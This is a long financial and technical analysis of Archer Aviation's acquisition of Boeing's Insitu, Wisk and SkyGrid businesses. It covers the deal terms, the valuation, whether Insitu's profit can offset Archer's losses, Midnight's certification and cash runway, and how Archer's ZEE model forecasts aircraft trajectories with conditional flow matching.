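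### The lock-up

Boeing agreed to wait 12 months after the closing before selling or transferring the shares it receives as payment. An exception in the August filing allows it to hedge the shares during that time and pledge them as collateral for the hedge or for a loan, as long as it does not have to hand over the shares before the lock-up ends. Goldstein has cited the lock-up as a sign of Boeing's commitment, but the exception weakens his point.

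Hedging means making a separate trade that gains when the shares lose value. Boeing could, for example, pay a bank for put options (rights to sell at a fixed price) that settle in cash. If Archer's shares then fell from $3.51 to $2.00, the bank would pay Boeing some or all of the difference. Boeing would still own every share but would no longer bear much of the risk of owning them. Banks that sell such options commonly protect themselves by selling borrowed shares, so a large hedge can push the price down much as a sale would. The exception is common and does not mean that Boeing will hedge.

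Archer must also file a registration statement within 10 days of the closing so that Boeing can resell its shares and warrants to the public. If the registration takes too long, Archer will owe Boeing a fee, but Boeing gives up any accrued fee if the registration takes effect before the lock-up ends. The filing will be routine and will not show that Boeing is about to sell.

On 1 December 2027, the lock-up will end and the warrants will become exercisable. Boeing can then sell a holding equal to nearly a fifth of Archer's share count before the deal. Investors may start to worry about a sale well before then.

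### Conditions and ways out

Besides the approvals from governments and the stock exchange, the closing required that no court or law block the sale, that each side's statements about itself be accurate enough, and that neither Archer nor the three businesses suffer a "Material Adverse Effect", the usual contract term for a serious and lasting setback. Boeing also promised not to look for other buyers in the meantime, so the price could not be compared with rival offers after August.

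Either company could have withdrawn if the sale had not closed by 9 May 2027, or three months later if only the regulatory approvals were still missing. Either could also have withdrawn if the other had seriously breached the agreement and failed to fix the breach, or if a court had permanently banned the sale.

Boeing had an unusual right to withdraw from the deal if Archer's enterprise value stayed below an agreed minimum for a set period. Enterprise value is roughly the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, minus its cash. Once Archer notified Boeing that this condition had been met, Boeing had five business days to use the right or lose it.

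Because Archer has so much cash, its enterprise value falls much faster than its share price. With 786 million shares and $1.6 billion of cash and short-term investments (the figure for the end of June), and ignoring debt, its enterprise value would have been about $3.3 billion at $6.26 a share and about $0.8 billion at $3.10. That is a fall of three-quarters, when the share price had halved.

The right gave Boeing some protection against a payment that was losing value, but the sale went ahead. Either Archer stayed above the minimum, so Boeing couldn't use the right, or Boeing could have withdrawn and chose not to. The closing is therefore weak evidence that Boeing was still happy with the price in December.

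### Whether the price was high or low

The payment is easiest to judge against Insitu's revenue, which is more than $200 million a year. If Wisk and SkyGrid are worth nothing, Archer paid for Insitu with shares worth about 2.7 times its annual revenue at the closing price, or 4.9 times at the August price. The warrants add less than half a year's revenue.

A multiple of 2.7 is not high for a growing, profitable defence business, but revenue is a crude measure. If Insitu's profit margin is 15%, it earns about $30 million a year and the shares cost Archer about 18 times that. If the margin is 5%, it earns $10 million and they cost about 55 times that. The companies have said that Insitu is profitable but have not disclosed its margin.

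Comparable sales are not much help. Boeing (2026) reports a $9.6 billion gain from its 2025 sale to Thoma Bravo, but a software business has very different costs from a drone factory. Joby's $500 million purchase of Resonant Sciences is more similar, since it also involved an air taxi developer buying a defence company, but a proper comparison would also need Resonant's revenue and profit.

In January 2022, Boeing put $450 million into Wisk alone. Nearly five years later, it received shares worth $545 million for Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid together. The comparison suggests that Boeing no longer valued Wisk highly, or expected it to keep costing more than it earned, although past spending does not show what a business is worth now.

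Because Archer paid in shares, the cost to its existing shareholders also depends on what those shares were worth. They gave up 16.5% of the old Archer in exchange for 83.5% of the three businesses, so they gain if the businesses are worth more than 19.75% of what Archer was worth without them. At the market price of $3.51 a share, the old Archer was worth about $2.8 billion, so the businesses need to be worth more than $545 million for them to gain.

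An investor who thinks the market misprices Archer's shares should put a different value on what Archer paid. Someone who thinks that Midnight will never make money, and that Archer was worth only its $1.6 billion of cash, should consider the purchase a success if the three businesses are worth more than about $316 million. Someone who thinks the shares were really worth $13.00 should want the businesses to be worth more than $2 billion, and should worry more about how much of the company Archer gave away while its shares were cheap. So people who doubt Midnight have more reason to think Archer paid a low price, because they think it paid in overvalued shares.

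The price at the closing looks low for what Archer got, provided that Insitu is as healthy as the companies say and that Archer can control Wisk's spending. Wisk may be worth less than nothing to a buyer that keeps funding it, and if it loses more each year than Insitu earns, the two businesses together will lose money. At August's price the purchase looked closer to fair, because Wisk and SkyGrid would have had to account for more of its value.

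Most of this rests on figures that no auditor has publicly confirmed. Airways pointed out that Insitu's exact profit, profit margin and order backlog were unknown, as was the period that the revenue figure covers. Archer also received the cash that Boeing had to leave in the businesses, which reduces what Archer effectively paid for the businesses themselves by the same amount.

Boeing has to give Archer audited and unaudited accounts for the three businesses within 60 days of the closing, by 30 January 2027. The agreement does not require Boeing to publish them, so Archer's own reporting duties will determine what investors see and when. The special meeting on the warrants could take place before shareholders have seen any accounts.

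Archer can claim compensation if the accounts or later events show that Boeing's statements in the contract about the businesses were wrong. Those statements remain in force for 18 months after the closing, until June 2028. Archer must claim first on an insurance policy that the companies took out for this purpose, and the agreement caps what either company can owe the other. Archer would have no claim merely because Insitu grew more slowly than Archer had hoped.

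## Whether Insitu's drone business can carry Archer's losses

Goldstein said in November that growth at Insitu could "meaningfully offset" the cost of bringing Midnight to market, according to 24/7 Wall St., but he gave no figures. Avi-Go's *Archer Aviation Rises 11%* (2026) took the purchase as a sign that air taxi developers are turning to acquired drone revenue to help fund certification and depend less on investors. Whether this works for Archer depends on how much profit Insitu makes and how quickly it can make more.

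### Insitu's drones and customers

Insitu's two main products are ScanEagle and a larger drone called Integrator. ScanEagle can fly for more than 18 hours with up to 17 pounds of cameras and other equipment, according to Archer's August shareholder letter. Integrator can fly for up to 27.5 hours, has a range of 2,000 nautical miles, and carries up to 50 pounds across ten bays, so one aircraft can take several kinds of sensor at once. Insitu built Integrator for the US Navy and Marine Corps, which call it the RQ-21A Blackjack.

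Integrator uses the same kind of catapult and hanging rope as ScanEagle. This equipment suits a ship, but on land the crew has to transport and find room for the catapult and the mast that holds the rope. Insitu has also developed a vertical take-off method that needs neither. A separate multirotor aircraft lifts the drone to flying height, releases it, and later catches it on a hanging line. The drone keeps most of its endurance because it doesn't have to carry lifting rotors for the whole flight.

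The drone follows a route or circles a point while its crew watches the video from the ground or the ship. Archer counts nearly 2 million flight hours over more than 175,000 flights, or about 11 hours a flight. A small battery-powered quadcopter usually stays up for less than an hour, so it can't do the same job.

The shareholder letter puts Insitu's total production at about 4,100 aircraft, compared with 3,500 in the joint announcement. The lower figure may leave out drones that Insitu built but never delivered. If the total is 4,100, the average drone has flown about 43 times, for a little under 500 hours in all. Some are new or in storage, but that is still a short life for an aircraft, and suggests that many wear out or crash. If so, Insitu gets regular replacement orders from customers who keep flying.

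Insitu has customers in 35 countries and earns an average of less than $6 million a year per country. A few large customers probably supply most of the revenue, so winning or losing a single programme could change the total noticeably.

Armed forces can buy the drones, with ground equipment, spare parts and training, or they can pay Insitu to fly surveillance missions with its own crews. Archer gave no split between aircraft and services in its letter, although the split affects how fast profit can grow. A factory with spare capacity can build more drones without adding many staff, but flying more missions takes more crews, so costs rise almost as fast as revenue.

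Demand for drones has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but much of it is for cheap ones. Quadcopters have taken over a lot of short-range surveillance, and several manufacturers sell simple fixed-wing drones that fly for a few hours. Both sides in Ukraine also use small interceptor drones to bring down fixed-wing surveillance drones, some of them about the size of ScanEagle. An army that expects to lose aircraft every week will care more about price than about an extra ten hours of endurance. Insitu's position looks stronger at sea, where distances are long and few cheap drones can operate from a ship. Goldstein is probably right that militaries want more surveillance drones, but they may not want more of Insitu's.

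### What "$200 million" and "profitable" mean

Goldstein wrote in the main text of the August letter that Insitu had over $200 million in "annual revenue", but a later page gives the figure as "$200M+ annualized revenue". An annualised figure can be revenue from a shorter period scaled up to a year, so one quarter with $50 million in sales would produce $200 million even if the other three were weaker. Drone deliveries tend to come in batches, so a good quarter is a poor guide to a year. The footnote bases the claim partly on estimates but doesn't specify which period Archer used.

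"Profitable" is even vaguer, because a business can make an operating profit and still lose money after interest and tax, or make a profit only on an adjusted measure. Insitu's costs may also change now that it has left Boeing. Large companies often provide their subsidiaries with insurance, legal work and computer systems, and don't always charge the full cost. AIN reported that Archer is folding Wisk and SkyGrid into its own air taxi and AI unit but will let Insitu operate more independently. Insitu may therefore have to pay for some of these services itself.

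Accounting rules will also make Insitu's profit harder to interpret. Archer has to put a value on Insitu's patents and customer contracts and write off most of that value over several years. This lowers reported profit but uses no cash, so Insitu could report less profit under Archer than it did under Boeing even if its sales and cash costs stay the same.

Archer's first results after the closing are likely to make its growth look stronger than it is. The fourth quarter will include one month of Insitu, which at $200 million a year is about $17 million of revenue. Archer forecast total revenue of only $5 million to $6 million for the quarter, so the forecast must exclude Insitu. Archer will probably report several times the revenue it forecast, and nearly all of the difference will come from Insitu. Comparing Insitu's 2027 sales with its 2026 sales will be more useful.

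### Archer's results in 2026

Archer (2026) reported a first-quarter net loss of $217.7 million on revenue of $1.6 million. The second-quarter loss was $45.5 million larger, according to the company's statement in Urban Air Mobility News' *Archer’s Q2 2006 results* (2026), or about $263.2 million. The fourth-quarter forecasts come from EconoTimes' *Archer Plans Piloted Midnight Flights in Los Angeles After FAA Approval* (2026).

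All figures in the table are in millions of dollars. "Liquidity" means cash, cash equivalents and short-term investments at the end of the quarter. The last two liquidity figures are estimates that assume Archer used $200 million a quarter and raised no new money.

| Quarter | Revenue | Net loss | Adjusted EBITDA loss | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 0.3 | 188.9 | 137.9 | 1,964.7 |
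| Q1 2026 | 1.6 | 217.7 | 172.5 | 1,775.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 5.0 | 263.2 | 177.1 | 1,560.6 |
| Q3 2026 | 5.1 | 274.6 | 170–200 (forecast) | about 1,360 (estimate) |
| Q4 2026 | 5–6 (forecast) | no forecast | 185–205 (forecast) | about 1,160 (estimate) |

24/7 Wall St. reported that Archer had $785.1 million in cash and equivalents at the end of the third quarter. That figure appears to leave out short-term investments, which came to $824.8 million in March, so the difference from the $1,560.6 million at the end of June probably does not mean that Archer spent half its money in three months.

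Archer's adjusted EBITDA loss is smaller than its net loss mainly because it excludes stock-based pay, which was $70.4 million in the first quarter. That pay used no cash, but it diluted other shareholders. Archer also excluded $37 million of interest and other income, and this adjustment made the loss larger.

Cash matters more than either measure for a company that could run out of money. In the first half of 2026, Archer used $305.5 million in its operations and spent $69.7 million on property and equipment, a total of about $375 million. Its adjusted EBITDA loss over the same period was about $350 million, so adjusted EBITDA gives a fair but slightly low estimate of how much cash Archer uses.

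Archer had an adjusted EBITDA loss of $481.8 million in 2025, and its results and forecasts for 2026 imply that the loss will grow to between $705 million and $755 million. The company attributes the increase to flight testing, certification and production of Midnight, to the hybrid aircraft it is developing with Anduril, and to ZEE.

Share sales more than doubled Archer's liquidity in 2025, from $834.5 million to $1,964.7 million, even though the company lost money all year. Its average share count was 42% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Insitu's profit would have to replace a large part of this funding to make much difference to shareholders.

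### How much Insitu could cover

Archer has not published Insitu's profit margin, so the margins of 10% and 20% used here are assumptions. Many defence manufacturers make around 10%, and 20% would be very good for a hardware company. The margin is Insitu's adjusted EBITDA as a percentage of its revenue, because Archer's loss is also measured by adjusted EBITDA.

The midpoint of Archer's fourth-quarter forecast is an adjusted EBITDA loss of $195 million, or $780 million a year at that rate. On revenue of $200 million, Insitu would make $20 million at a 10% margin and $40 million at a 20% margin. That would cover 2.6% or 5.1% of Archer's adjusted EBITDA loss, and 1.8% or 3.6% of its net loss, which is running at about $1.1 billion a year.

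| Insitu's annual revenue | Profit at an assumed 10% margin | Share of a $780 million loss | Profit at an assumed 20% margin | Share of a $780 million loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million (now) | $20 million | 2.6% | $40 million | 5.1% |
| $400 million | $40 million | 5.1% | $80 million | 10.3% |
| $1 billion | $100 million | 12.8% | $200 million | 25.6% |
| $3.9 billion | $390 million | 50% | $780 million | 100% |

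Insitu would have to grow to nearly 20 times its current size to cover the whole loss at a 20% margin, or 39 times at 10%. Even the fivefold growth that Goldstein imagined when he compared Archer with Boeing would cover a quarter of the loss at best.

Goldstein could fairly object that he was talking about Midnight, and that some of Archer's loss comes from other work. Archer does not report Midnight's costs separately. If Midnight accounts for half of the $780 million, Insitu's present profit would cover 5% to 10% of that half. At the higher margin, doubling Insitu's sales would pay for a fifth of Midnight's cost, which most people would probably call meaningful.

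Insitu has to pay its own engineers and suppliers out of its $200 million in revenue, and only what remains can go to Midnight. The full $200 million equals more than a quarter of Archer's yearly operating expenses at the first-quarter rate, excluding stock-based compensation and a few smaller items, so comparing revenue with spending makes the claim look much stronger than it is.

Doubling sales in 2027 would be hard. Goldstein said that Insitu's present revenue largely reflects sales it made years ago. If that delay is typical, orders that Archer wins in 2027 will bring in most of their revenue after that year. Archer could deliver more drones next year only if Insitu already has the orders, or if customers are in enough of a hurry to skip the usual wait.

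Fast growth also uses cash up front, because Insitu has to buy parts and pay workers months before a government pays for the finished drones. Suppose each extra dollar of yearly sales ties up 20 cents. Growing from $200 million to $400 million would then tie up $40 million, which is all of that year's profit at a 10% margin and half of it at 20%. The money comes back if growth slows, but that does little for a company that needs cash in 2027.

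Insitu's profit would also have to cover Wisk's costs, for which Archer gave no figure in its August letter. Insitu's assumed profit is $20 million to $40 million a year, and employing 160 people at Wisk, at an assumed cost of $250,000 each, would use up even the higher amount. Wisk is flight-testing two prototypes of a pilotless air taxi, so it almost certainly spends more than $40 million a year.

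This creates a conflict between two of Goldstein's promises. In August he said he had told his team to integrate the three businesses in a way that would "not structurally increase" Archer's cash burn. To keep that promise, Archer has to cover Wisk's costs with Insitu's profit, with savings elsewhere, or by shrinking Wisk. Any Insitu profit spent on Wisk can't also offset the cost of Midnight. The planned cost cuts could matter more to Archer's cash than anything Insitu earns in 2027.

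Archer's spending has been rising much faster than Insitu could plausibly grow. If Archer meets the middle of its forecast, its quarterly adjusted EBITDA loss will be about $57 million larger in the fourth quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Over four quarters, an increase of that size comes to about $228 million, or six to eleven times Insitu's assumed profit.

Insitu may help Archer more by making it easier to raise money. Lenders are more willing to lend to profitable defence manufacturers than to companies that have only losses. If a bank would lend three times Insitu's yearly profit, Archer could borrow $60 million to $120 million, enough for one or two months. Investors may also pay more for shares in a company with real sales. A $400 million share sale, the smallest that would oblige Boeing to buy more stock, would raise 10 to 20 times Insitu's assumed yearly profit, so even modestly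 better terms would be valuable.

### Midnight's certification and Archer's cash

Archer's cash has to last at least until Midnight can carry passengers in normal service, and probably well beyond that, because building aircraft in quantity is also expensive. In April 2026 Archer completed the third of the FAA's four phases of type certification and said it was the first eVTOL company to do so. It still has to complete the formal tests and analysis in the fourth phase.

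As of 9 November, Midnight had not yet made the piloted transition that Goldstein had promised by the end of the year. He said that the aircraft was flying faster with each flight and that the team was in "the final push", according to 24/7 Wall St. Midnight's earlier flights, in hover and from runways, tested only the two ends of the manoeuvre. In between, the propellers and the wing share the load in proportions that change from second to second.

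After completing one transition, Archer would still have to show that Midnight can do it safely at different weights, in wind, and after a motor or battery has failed. Work on the structure, batteries and software can continue in the meantime. But an air taxi can't operate from small city sites without transition, so a long delay in transition testing would hold up everything else.

The FAA has also given Midnight a Market Survey Special Airworthiness Certificate, which Archer announced on 9 November. This experimental certificate lets a manufacturer demonstrate an aircraft to possible customers and train their crews, but not carry passengers for pay. Archer said the certificate would allow piloted flights in Los Angeles within weeks. In October the company flew Midnight more than 300 miles on a tour of Northern California, including flights around San Francisco Bay and Oakland's airport.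 These flights give Archer experience of real airports and busy airspace, but they fall far short of type certification.

The federal pilot programme for eVTOLs gives Archer another route to early operations. Archer is an air taxi partner in three winning applications that cover eight states, and as of August it planned to begin in Texas before the end of the year. The programme may bring in some income before certification, but the fourth-quarter revenue forecast is only $5 million to $6 million, so any such income is likely to be small at first.

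If Archer used up $200 million a quarter, the cash it had at the end of June 2026 would last until about the middle of June 2028. That is a month before the opening of the Los Angeles Olympics, where Archer is to be the official air taxi provider. The estimate ignores Wisk's costs and the cash that came with the three businesses. Archer would have to raise money much earlier, because suppliers, staff and investors start to worry well before a company runs out of cash.

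On these assumptions, Archer would have about $360 million left if it got its type certificate at the end of 2027. That is less than half a year's spending, at a time when it would need to increase production. If certification came a year later, Archer would have run out of money and would need at least $440 million more. The Motley Fool's *Archer Guided to a $200 Million Quarterly Loss* (2026) noted that liquidity had already fallen by about $400 million in the first half of 2026. At that rate, a year's delay would cost about $800 million, or 20 to 40 years of Insitu's assumed profit. The certification date therefore matters far more to Archer's finances than anything Insitu is likely to do in the next two years.

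### Income from Archer's work with Anduril

Archer's other possible source of defence revenue is its work with Anduril, which has already brought in a little. In the third quarter, Archer delivered engines and battery packs for Omen, an autonomous aircraft that Anduril is developing. These deliveries helped Archer beat analysts' revenue forecasts by 43%, but that was only about $1.5 million. Revenue rose by just $0.1 million from the previous quarter, and Archer's fourth-quarter forecast suggests no sudden increase.

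Selling powertrains is still an attractive business for Archer. The company has already paid to develop the technology for Midnight, and it can earn money from Omen without FAA approval to carry passengers. Its earnings would depend on how many of the aircraft Anduril sells. If Omen goes into large-scale production, Archer would have a steady income from parts it needs to learn to make in quantity anyway.

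Halo and Thunder are much bigger bets. They belong to Group 5, the US military's largest class of drones. Goldstein said on Archer's August earnings call that the idea came from Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey and that the companies announced their partnership at the end of 2024. Archer hopes to sell Halo for cargo, medical, humanitarian and maritime work.

The timing makes it hard for either aircraft to pay for Midnight. Archer plans the first full-scale flight for late 2027 and deliveries from 2029, by which time its present cash would have run out. Until then the programme adds to Archer's losses. Archer named the hybrid aircraft as one reason for its higher spending in each of the first two quarters of 2026.

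Government development contracts could bring in money sooner. Armed forces often pay for a new aircraft in stages, first for a design, then for prototypes, then for production, and they can drop a competitor at each stage. In May Archer expected to start winning such awards before the end of 2026. It announced none in its August letter, which listed its ability to win bids as a risk. Since Thunder is Anduril's version of the aircraft, the military would probably sign the main contract with Anduril, and Archer would get only part of the money.

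An early award would therefore matter more as evidence that the military wants Thunder than as income. A contract that covered Archer's share of the development costs would slow the growth of its losses. It would offset Midnight's costs only if it paid more than Archer spends on the hybrid aircraft, which is unusual for a development contract.

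## ZEE, SkyGrid and the claim of a physical AI platform

Archer had its own AI programme before it bought anything from Boeing, so its claim to have a platform depends on whether ZEE and the three businesses improve one another.

### What goes into ZEE

Archer (2026) announced ZEE on 15 July as a single model built on several kinds of aviation data. One is ADS-B, the radio signal aircraft use to broadcast their position and speed, which Archer collects through more than 6,000 receivers worldwide. The others are radio calls between pilots and controllers, maps and charts, terrain, weather, and readings from aircraft. Nearly 100 researchers and engineers work on ZEE under Mario Srouji, who previously worked at Apple. In its first-quarter results, Archer credited its progress in AI to partnerships with NVIDIA, Palantir and Starlink.

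Combining these sources makes sense because each has information the others lack. A flight track might show an aircraft slowing near a junction, while a radio call shows that the controller has just told the pilot to turn there. But ZEE's two known abilities, transcribing speech and forecasting aircraft paths, need very different outputs, and Archer did not explain in its July and August releases whether one network does both. If ZEE is two networks under one name, success at transcription is little evidence of how well it forecasts.

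Goldstein said in July that the company owning "the data and the foundation model" would help lead aviation into its next era. But Archer cannot easily keep much of ZEE's data to itself, because ADS-B signals and most air traffic radio are unencrypted and anyone with a suitable receiver can record them. The OpenSky network already supplies ADS-B data to researchers. Any advantage Archer has more likely comes from its engineers and from cleaning and combining the data.

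On 5 August, Archer (2026) announced that ZEE could forecast the paths of aircraft on the ground at an airport "minutes into the future". Ground movements are hard to forecast because aircraft stop, wait and choose between taxiways. They also matter for safety, and Archer says runway-related incidents account for 30% to 40% of aviation accidents worldwide.

To make these forecasts, ZEE needs the airport's layout, which it gets from satellite photographs. A vision transformer, a common type of image-processing network, cuts each photograph into small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list using the others, so that it can identify a patch of tarmac as part of a taxiway from its surroundings. Satellite photographs exist for nearly every airport, so Archer doesn't have to draw maps by hand. But they don't show that a taxiway closed this morning, or where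 a controller has told an aircraft to wait.

### How conditional flow matching works

Archer produces ZEE's forecasts with conditional flow matching, a way of training a network to generate realistic examples, in this case of future paths. The network can generate as many different paths as the user wants, whereas many forecasting programs give only one. More likely paths should come up more often.

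Archer's release gives only an outline, but Figuet, Krauth and Barry (2026), in *Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction with Conditional Flow Matching*, set out the whole method for aircraft in flight. Let x₁ be a real path from past data, written as a list of numbers such as the aircraft's position every five seconds. Let ε be a list of random numbers ("noise") of the same length. In training, the computer mixes the two in a proportion t, which it picks at random between 0 and 1:

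xₜ = (1 − t)ε + t·x₁

As t rises from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from pure noise to the real path, at a constant velocity of x₁ − ε. This velocity is the rate at which noise turns into a path, not the aircraft's speed.

The network receives the mixture, the value of t, and the context c, which includes the aircraft's recent movements and, in ZEE's case, the satellite photograph. It does not receive x₁ or ε. From what it has, it must estimate the velocity, and training makes its average squared error as small as possible:

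L = E‖v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − ε)‖²

Here v is the network's estimate and E is the average over many real paths, noise lists and values of t. The method is called "conditional" because it works with one real path at a time, which makes the correct velocity easy to calculate.

To make a forecast, the computer draws fresh noise and moves it in small steps at the velocity the network estimates, from t = 0 to t = 1:

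dxₜ/dt = v(xₜ, t, c)

The list it ends up with is one possible future path. Starting again with different noise gives another.

### An aircraft at a taxiway junction

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing towards a junction where it can go straight on or turn left. In past data, 70% of aircraft in this position went straight on and 30% turned. For simplicity, the forecast is a single number, the aircraft's distance left of its present line after 30 seconds, in units of 60 metres. Going straight on gives 0 and turning gives 1.

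A program that makes one forecast and minimises its squared error will output the average, 0.3. This puts the aircraft 18 metres to the left, on the grass between the two taxiways, where aircraft never go.

In one step of flow-matching training, the computer might pick a past aircraft that turned (x₁ = 1), noise of −0.4, and t = 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.05, and the correct velocity is 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4. An aircraft that went straight on (x₁ = 0) could produce the same mixture with a velocity of only about 0.07. Because the same mixture can come from either aircraft, the network learns an average of the velocities, weighted by how likely each is. When t is small, this average moves all the mixtures towards the middle. As t approaches 1, they separate into two groups, one at 0 and one at 1.

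With this single number, a perfectly trained network would turn every starting value above about 0.52 into a forecast of a left turn and every lower value into a forecast of straight flight. The starting values are drawn at random from a standard bell curve, and about 30% of them exceed 0.52, so about 30 forecasts in 100 would show the aircraft turning.

If a second aircraft is approaching along the left-hand taxiway, the software can count the predicted futures in which the two meet and estimate the risk at about 30%. A forecast based on the first aircraft keeping its speed and direction would show no risk. If the first aircraft then brakes, and most aircraft that brake there go on to turn, the estimated risk might rise to 80% before the turn begins. That could give a controller a few seconds to stop one of the aircraft.

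The percentage is useful only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

### How accurate such forecasts are

Archer said its early results were "strong" when measured against real tracking data. The August release contains no error figures and refers readers to a technical blog for details. Published research gives some idea of what good figures would look like.

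Figuet and colleagues trained their network on a month of ADS-B data from OpenSky, for flights above 19,500 feet over Switzerland. The network takes in 60 seconds of an aircraft's movement and forecasts the next 60 seconds as 12 points, with seven numbers for each (position, velocity and rate of turn). They used a million training examples and made sure at least 30% contained a turn, because aircraft at that height mostly fly straight.

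For positions 60 seconds ahead, the average of the network's forecasts was typically off by about 220 metres, compared with about 320 metres when assuming constant velocity. The network's error was about 30% smaller, but both are small given that an airliner covers roughly 14 kilometres in a minute. The closest of the network's many forecasts was within 50 metres on average. But nobody can know in advance which forecast will be closest, so this figure shows only that at least one was usually near the true path.

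The network was not well calibrated. Its forecasts spread more widely to the sides and along the flight path than real aircraft did, which could cause unnecessary alerts. A few of its predicted paths also wobbled in ways no aircraft would fly. In the journal's *Reviews and Responses for Generative Short-Term Aircraft Trajectory Prediction*, a reviewer suggested using flow matching only to forecast where an aircraft intends to go and leaving the exact movement to a model of flight physics. This could also make the forecasts easier for controllers to understand.

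Figuet and colleagues tested the network on a real incident in which one aircraft descended through the level of another and the two came too close. They generated 100 possible future paths for each aircraft and compared all 10,000 pairs. In 83% of the pairs the aircraft broke the separation rules (5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically), and in 0.36% they came close enough to count as a collision. The 95% confidence interval they give for the collision risk, 0.25% to 0.50%, looks too narrow because the 10,000 pairs reuse the same 200 paths and are not independent. They also chose an encounter they knew had gone wrong, so the test doesn't show how often the network would raise a false alarm.

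*Amelia* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2024), from Carnegie Mellon University, is a closer comparison for movements on the ground. The team collected more than two years of position reports from an FAA data feed covering 42 American airports, and trained a forecasting model on 292 days of data from 10 of them. The model takes in 10 seconds of movement and forecasts the next 50. It uses each aircraft's past positions, the other traffic nearby, and a map of the runways and taxiways that the team built from OpenStreetMap. Unlike a flow-matching network, it produces a fixed number of candidate paths, each with a probability.

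The table gives average results across the 10 test airports. As these measures are usually defined, each figure counts only the candidate path closest to the actual one, so a controller would see larger errors.

| Airports used for training | Average error over the 50 seconds | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Only the airport being tested | 22 m | 54 m |
| All ten | 23 m | 57 m |
| Seven | 23 m | 58 m |
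| Four | 25 m | 58 m |
| Two | 30 m | 75 m |
| One (Chicago Midway) | 42 m | 108 m |

An error of 54 metres is small compared with the several hundred metres an aircraft may have taxied in that time, but it is large near a runway. At large American airports, aircraft wait for permission to enter the runway at a line roughly 75 to 85 metres from its centre, so an error of that size can be the difference between an aircraft waiting safely and one in the path of a landing airliner.

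Errors also grow quickly with time. Navarro and colleagues' model had an average final error of 12 metres at 20 seconds and 54 metres at 50 seconds. If the error kept growing at that rate, 1.4 metres a second, it would reach about 150 metres at two minutes. This is a crude projection, and ZEE may do much better, but it shows how hard it is to forecast "minutes into the future". Archer's figures would be most useful if they covered several time spans and included the errors of a simple constant-speed forecast on the same data.

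Controllers would also need to know how often the software raises false alarms. If it checked 1,000 encounters a day at an airport and wrongly flagged 1% of them, controllers would get 10 false alarms a day. If a dangerous encounter happened once a month, they would get about 300 false alarms for each real one and would probably start ignoring the warnings.

Archer faces competition in this field from free research. Navarro and colleagues released their data, code and trained model, and Figuet and colleagues released their code, so a rival could build a basic ground-traffic forecaster without a drone fleet or a purchase like Archer's. Boeing helped pay for the Carnegie Mellon work.

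### ZEE at Hawthorne, in the cockpit and in the tower

Archer is testing ZEE's ground forecasts at Hawthorne Airport in Los Angeles, which it controls under a master lease it took over from the city in December 2025. This makes testing easy, but it also means one company developed the model, controls the test site and reported the results. Archer said in August that larger tests had begun and it would set up pilot programmes with outside partners.

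Hawthorne is a small airport with a single runway, so good results there may not carry over to larger ones. When Navarro and colleagues trained their model only on Chicago Midway, its final error was 29 metres at Midway and 141 metres at Newark. Training on more airports helped, but unevenly. A model trained on seven other airports did about as well at Los Angeles and New York's JFK as models trained specifically for those two. At New Orleans, its final error was 55 metres, compared with 26 for the specialised model.

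Small airports have the opposite problem, because many have too little recorded traffic to train a model. Murad, Ruocco and colleagues (2025) studied one remedy by adapting flow-matching and related models, trained on landings at Zurich, to Dublin. ZEE's satellite photographs may also help, since they give the model an airport's layout even when there is little traffic data for it. Good results at several airports that Archer had left out of the training data would be good evidence that the photographs help.

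ZEE's first announced products deal with speech instead. In November, Archer and Jeppesen ForeFlight, the flight-planning business that Boeing sold in 2025, said they would use ZEE to transcribe controllers' instructions in an iPad app for pilots. The model runs on the iPad without a connection, according to AIN's *Archer, Jeppesen ForeFlight To Bring ATC Transcription to Mobile Devices* (2026), and Archer trained it on more than 100,000 hours of recorded radio traffic. A written record could help pilots repeat instructions back correctly. The companies say pilots make mistakes more than 25% of the time when a controller gives four or more instructions at once.

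ZEE would have to transcribe instructions very accurately, because one wrong digit can send an aircraft to the wrong altitude. If a model gets 95% of words right and its errors are independent, it will transcribe a 20-word instruction perfectly only 36% of the time. At 99%, this rises to 82%. Jeppesen ForeFlight is measuring ZEE's accuracy on real recordings, and the companies expect to give more details in early 2027. *AI Transcriptions Are Coming to ForeFlight Mobile* (Daleo, 2026) reports that work to add ZEE to the app had only just begun in November.

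On 1 December, the day Archer completed its purchase from Boeing, Midwest Air Traffic Control Service announced that it would use ZEE too. Midwest runs control towers for the FAA under contract, including the one at Oshkosh, Wisconsin. Its staff will use ZEE for "real-time event data" and to play back and transcribe radio calls, according to *Oshkosh ATC Provider Plans AI Integration* (Daleo, 2026). *Contract Towers to Adopt AI Technology* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Midwest also plans to use it for incident investigations and controller training.

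*Archer's Aviation AI Is Heading Into the Control Tower* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rollout is to cover more than 100 towers in the US and abroad. ZEE will turn radio calls into searchable text and match them to the aircraft's movements at the time. Staff currently have to replay the audio by hand to do this. This is a sensible first use because an investigator who doubts a transcript can go back to the recording, while a pilot in busy airspace may have only seconds to decide whether to trust the screen.

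Midwest is a real customer, but transcription for one tower operator is unlikely to pay for ZEE. If Archer's AI team costs an assumed $400,000 per person each year, 100 people cost $40 million. Archer would have to charge 100 towers $400,000 each per year to recover that, which seems far too much for this kind of software. It needs many more customers or a more valuable product, such as the traffic management system it hopes to build with SkyGrid.

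### What SkyGrid's software does

In its August shareholder letter, Archer said SkyGrid's software mainly checks flight plans, tracks traffic, times flights, prevents conflicts and changes routes. The software combines data from several sources into a digital model of the airspace for controllers.

A typical system of this kind starts with a flight plan, which gives a route, altitudes and times. The software first checks that the plan is possible and permitted, for example that the route avoids closed airspace and bad weather. It then works out where the aircraft should be at each moment and compares this with every other plan it has accepted.

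For example, the planned routes of two air taxis might cross at right angles at the same height, with both aircraft flying at 50 metres a second (about 110 miles per hour). The second would reach the crossing point 20 seconds after the first. They would be closest 10 seconds after the first had crossed, when each was 500 metres from the crossing point and they were about 707 metres apart. If the rules required a kilometre between them, the software would reject or change the second aircraft's plan. Delaying the second aircraft by about 9 seconds would be enough, as would changing its height.

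Once the aircraft are flying, the software compares their reported positions with their plans. If one is late or off course, the software repeats the conflict check from the aircraft's actual position and suggests a new route or time.

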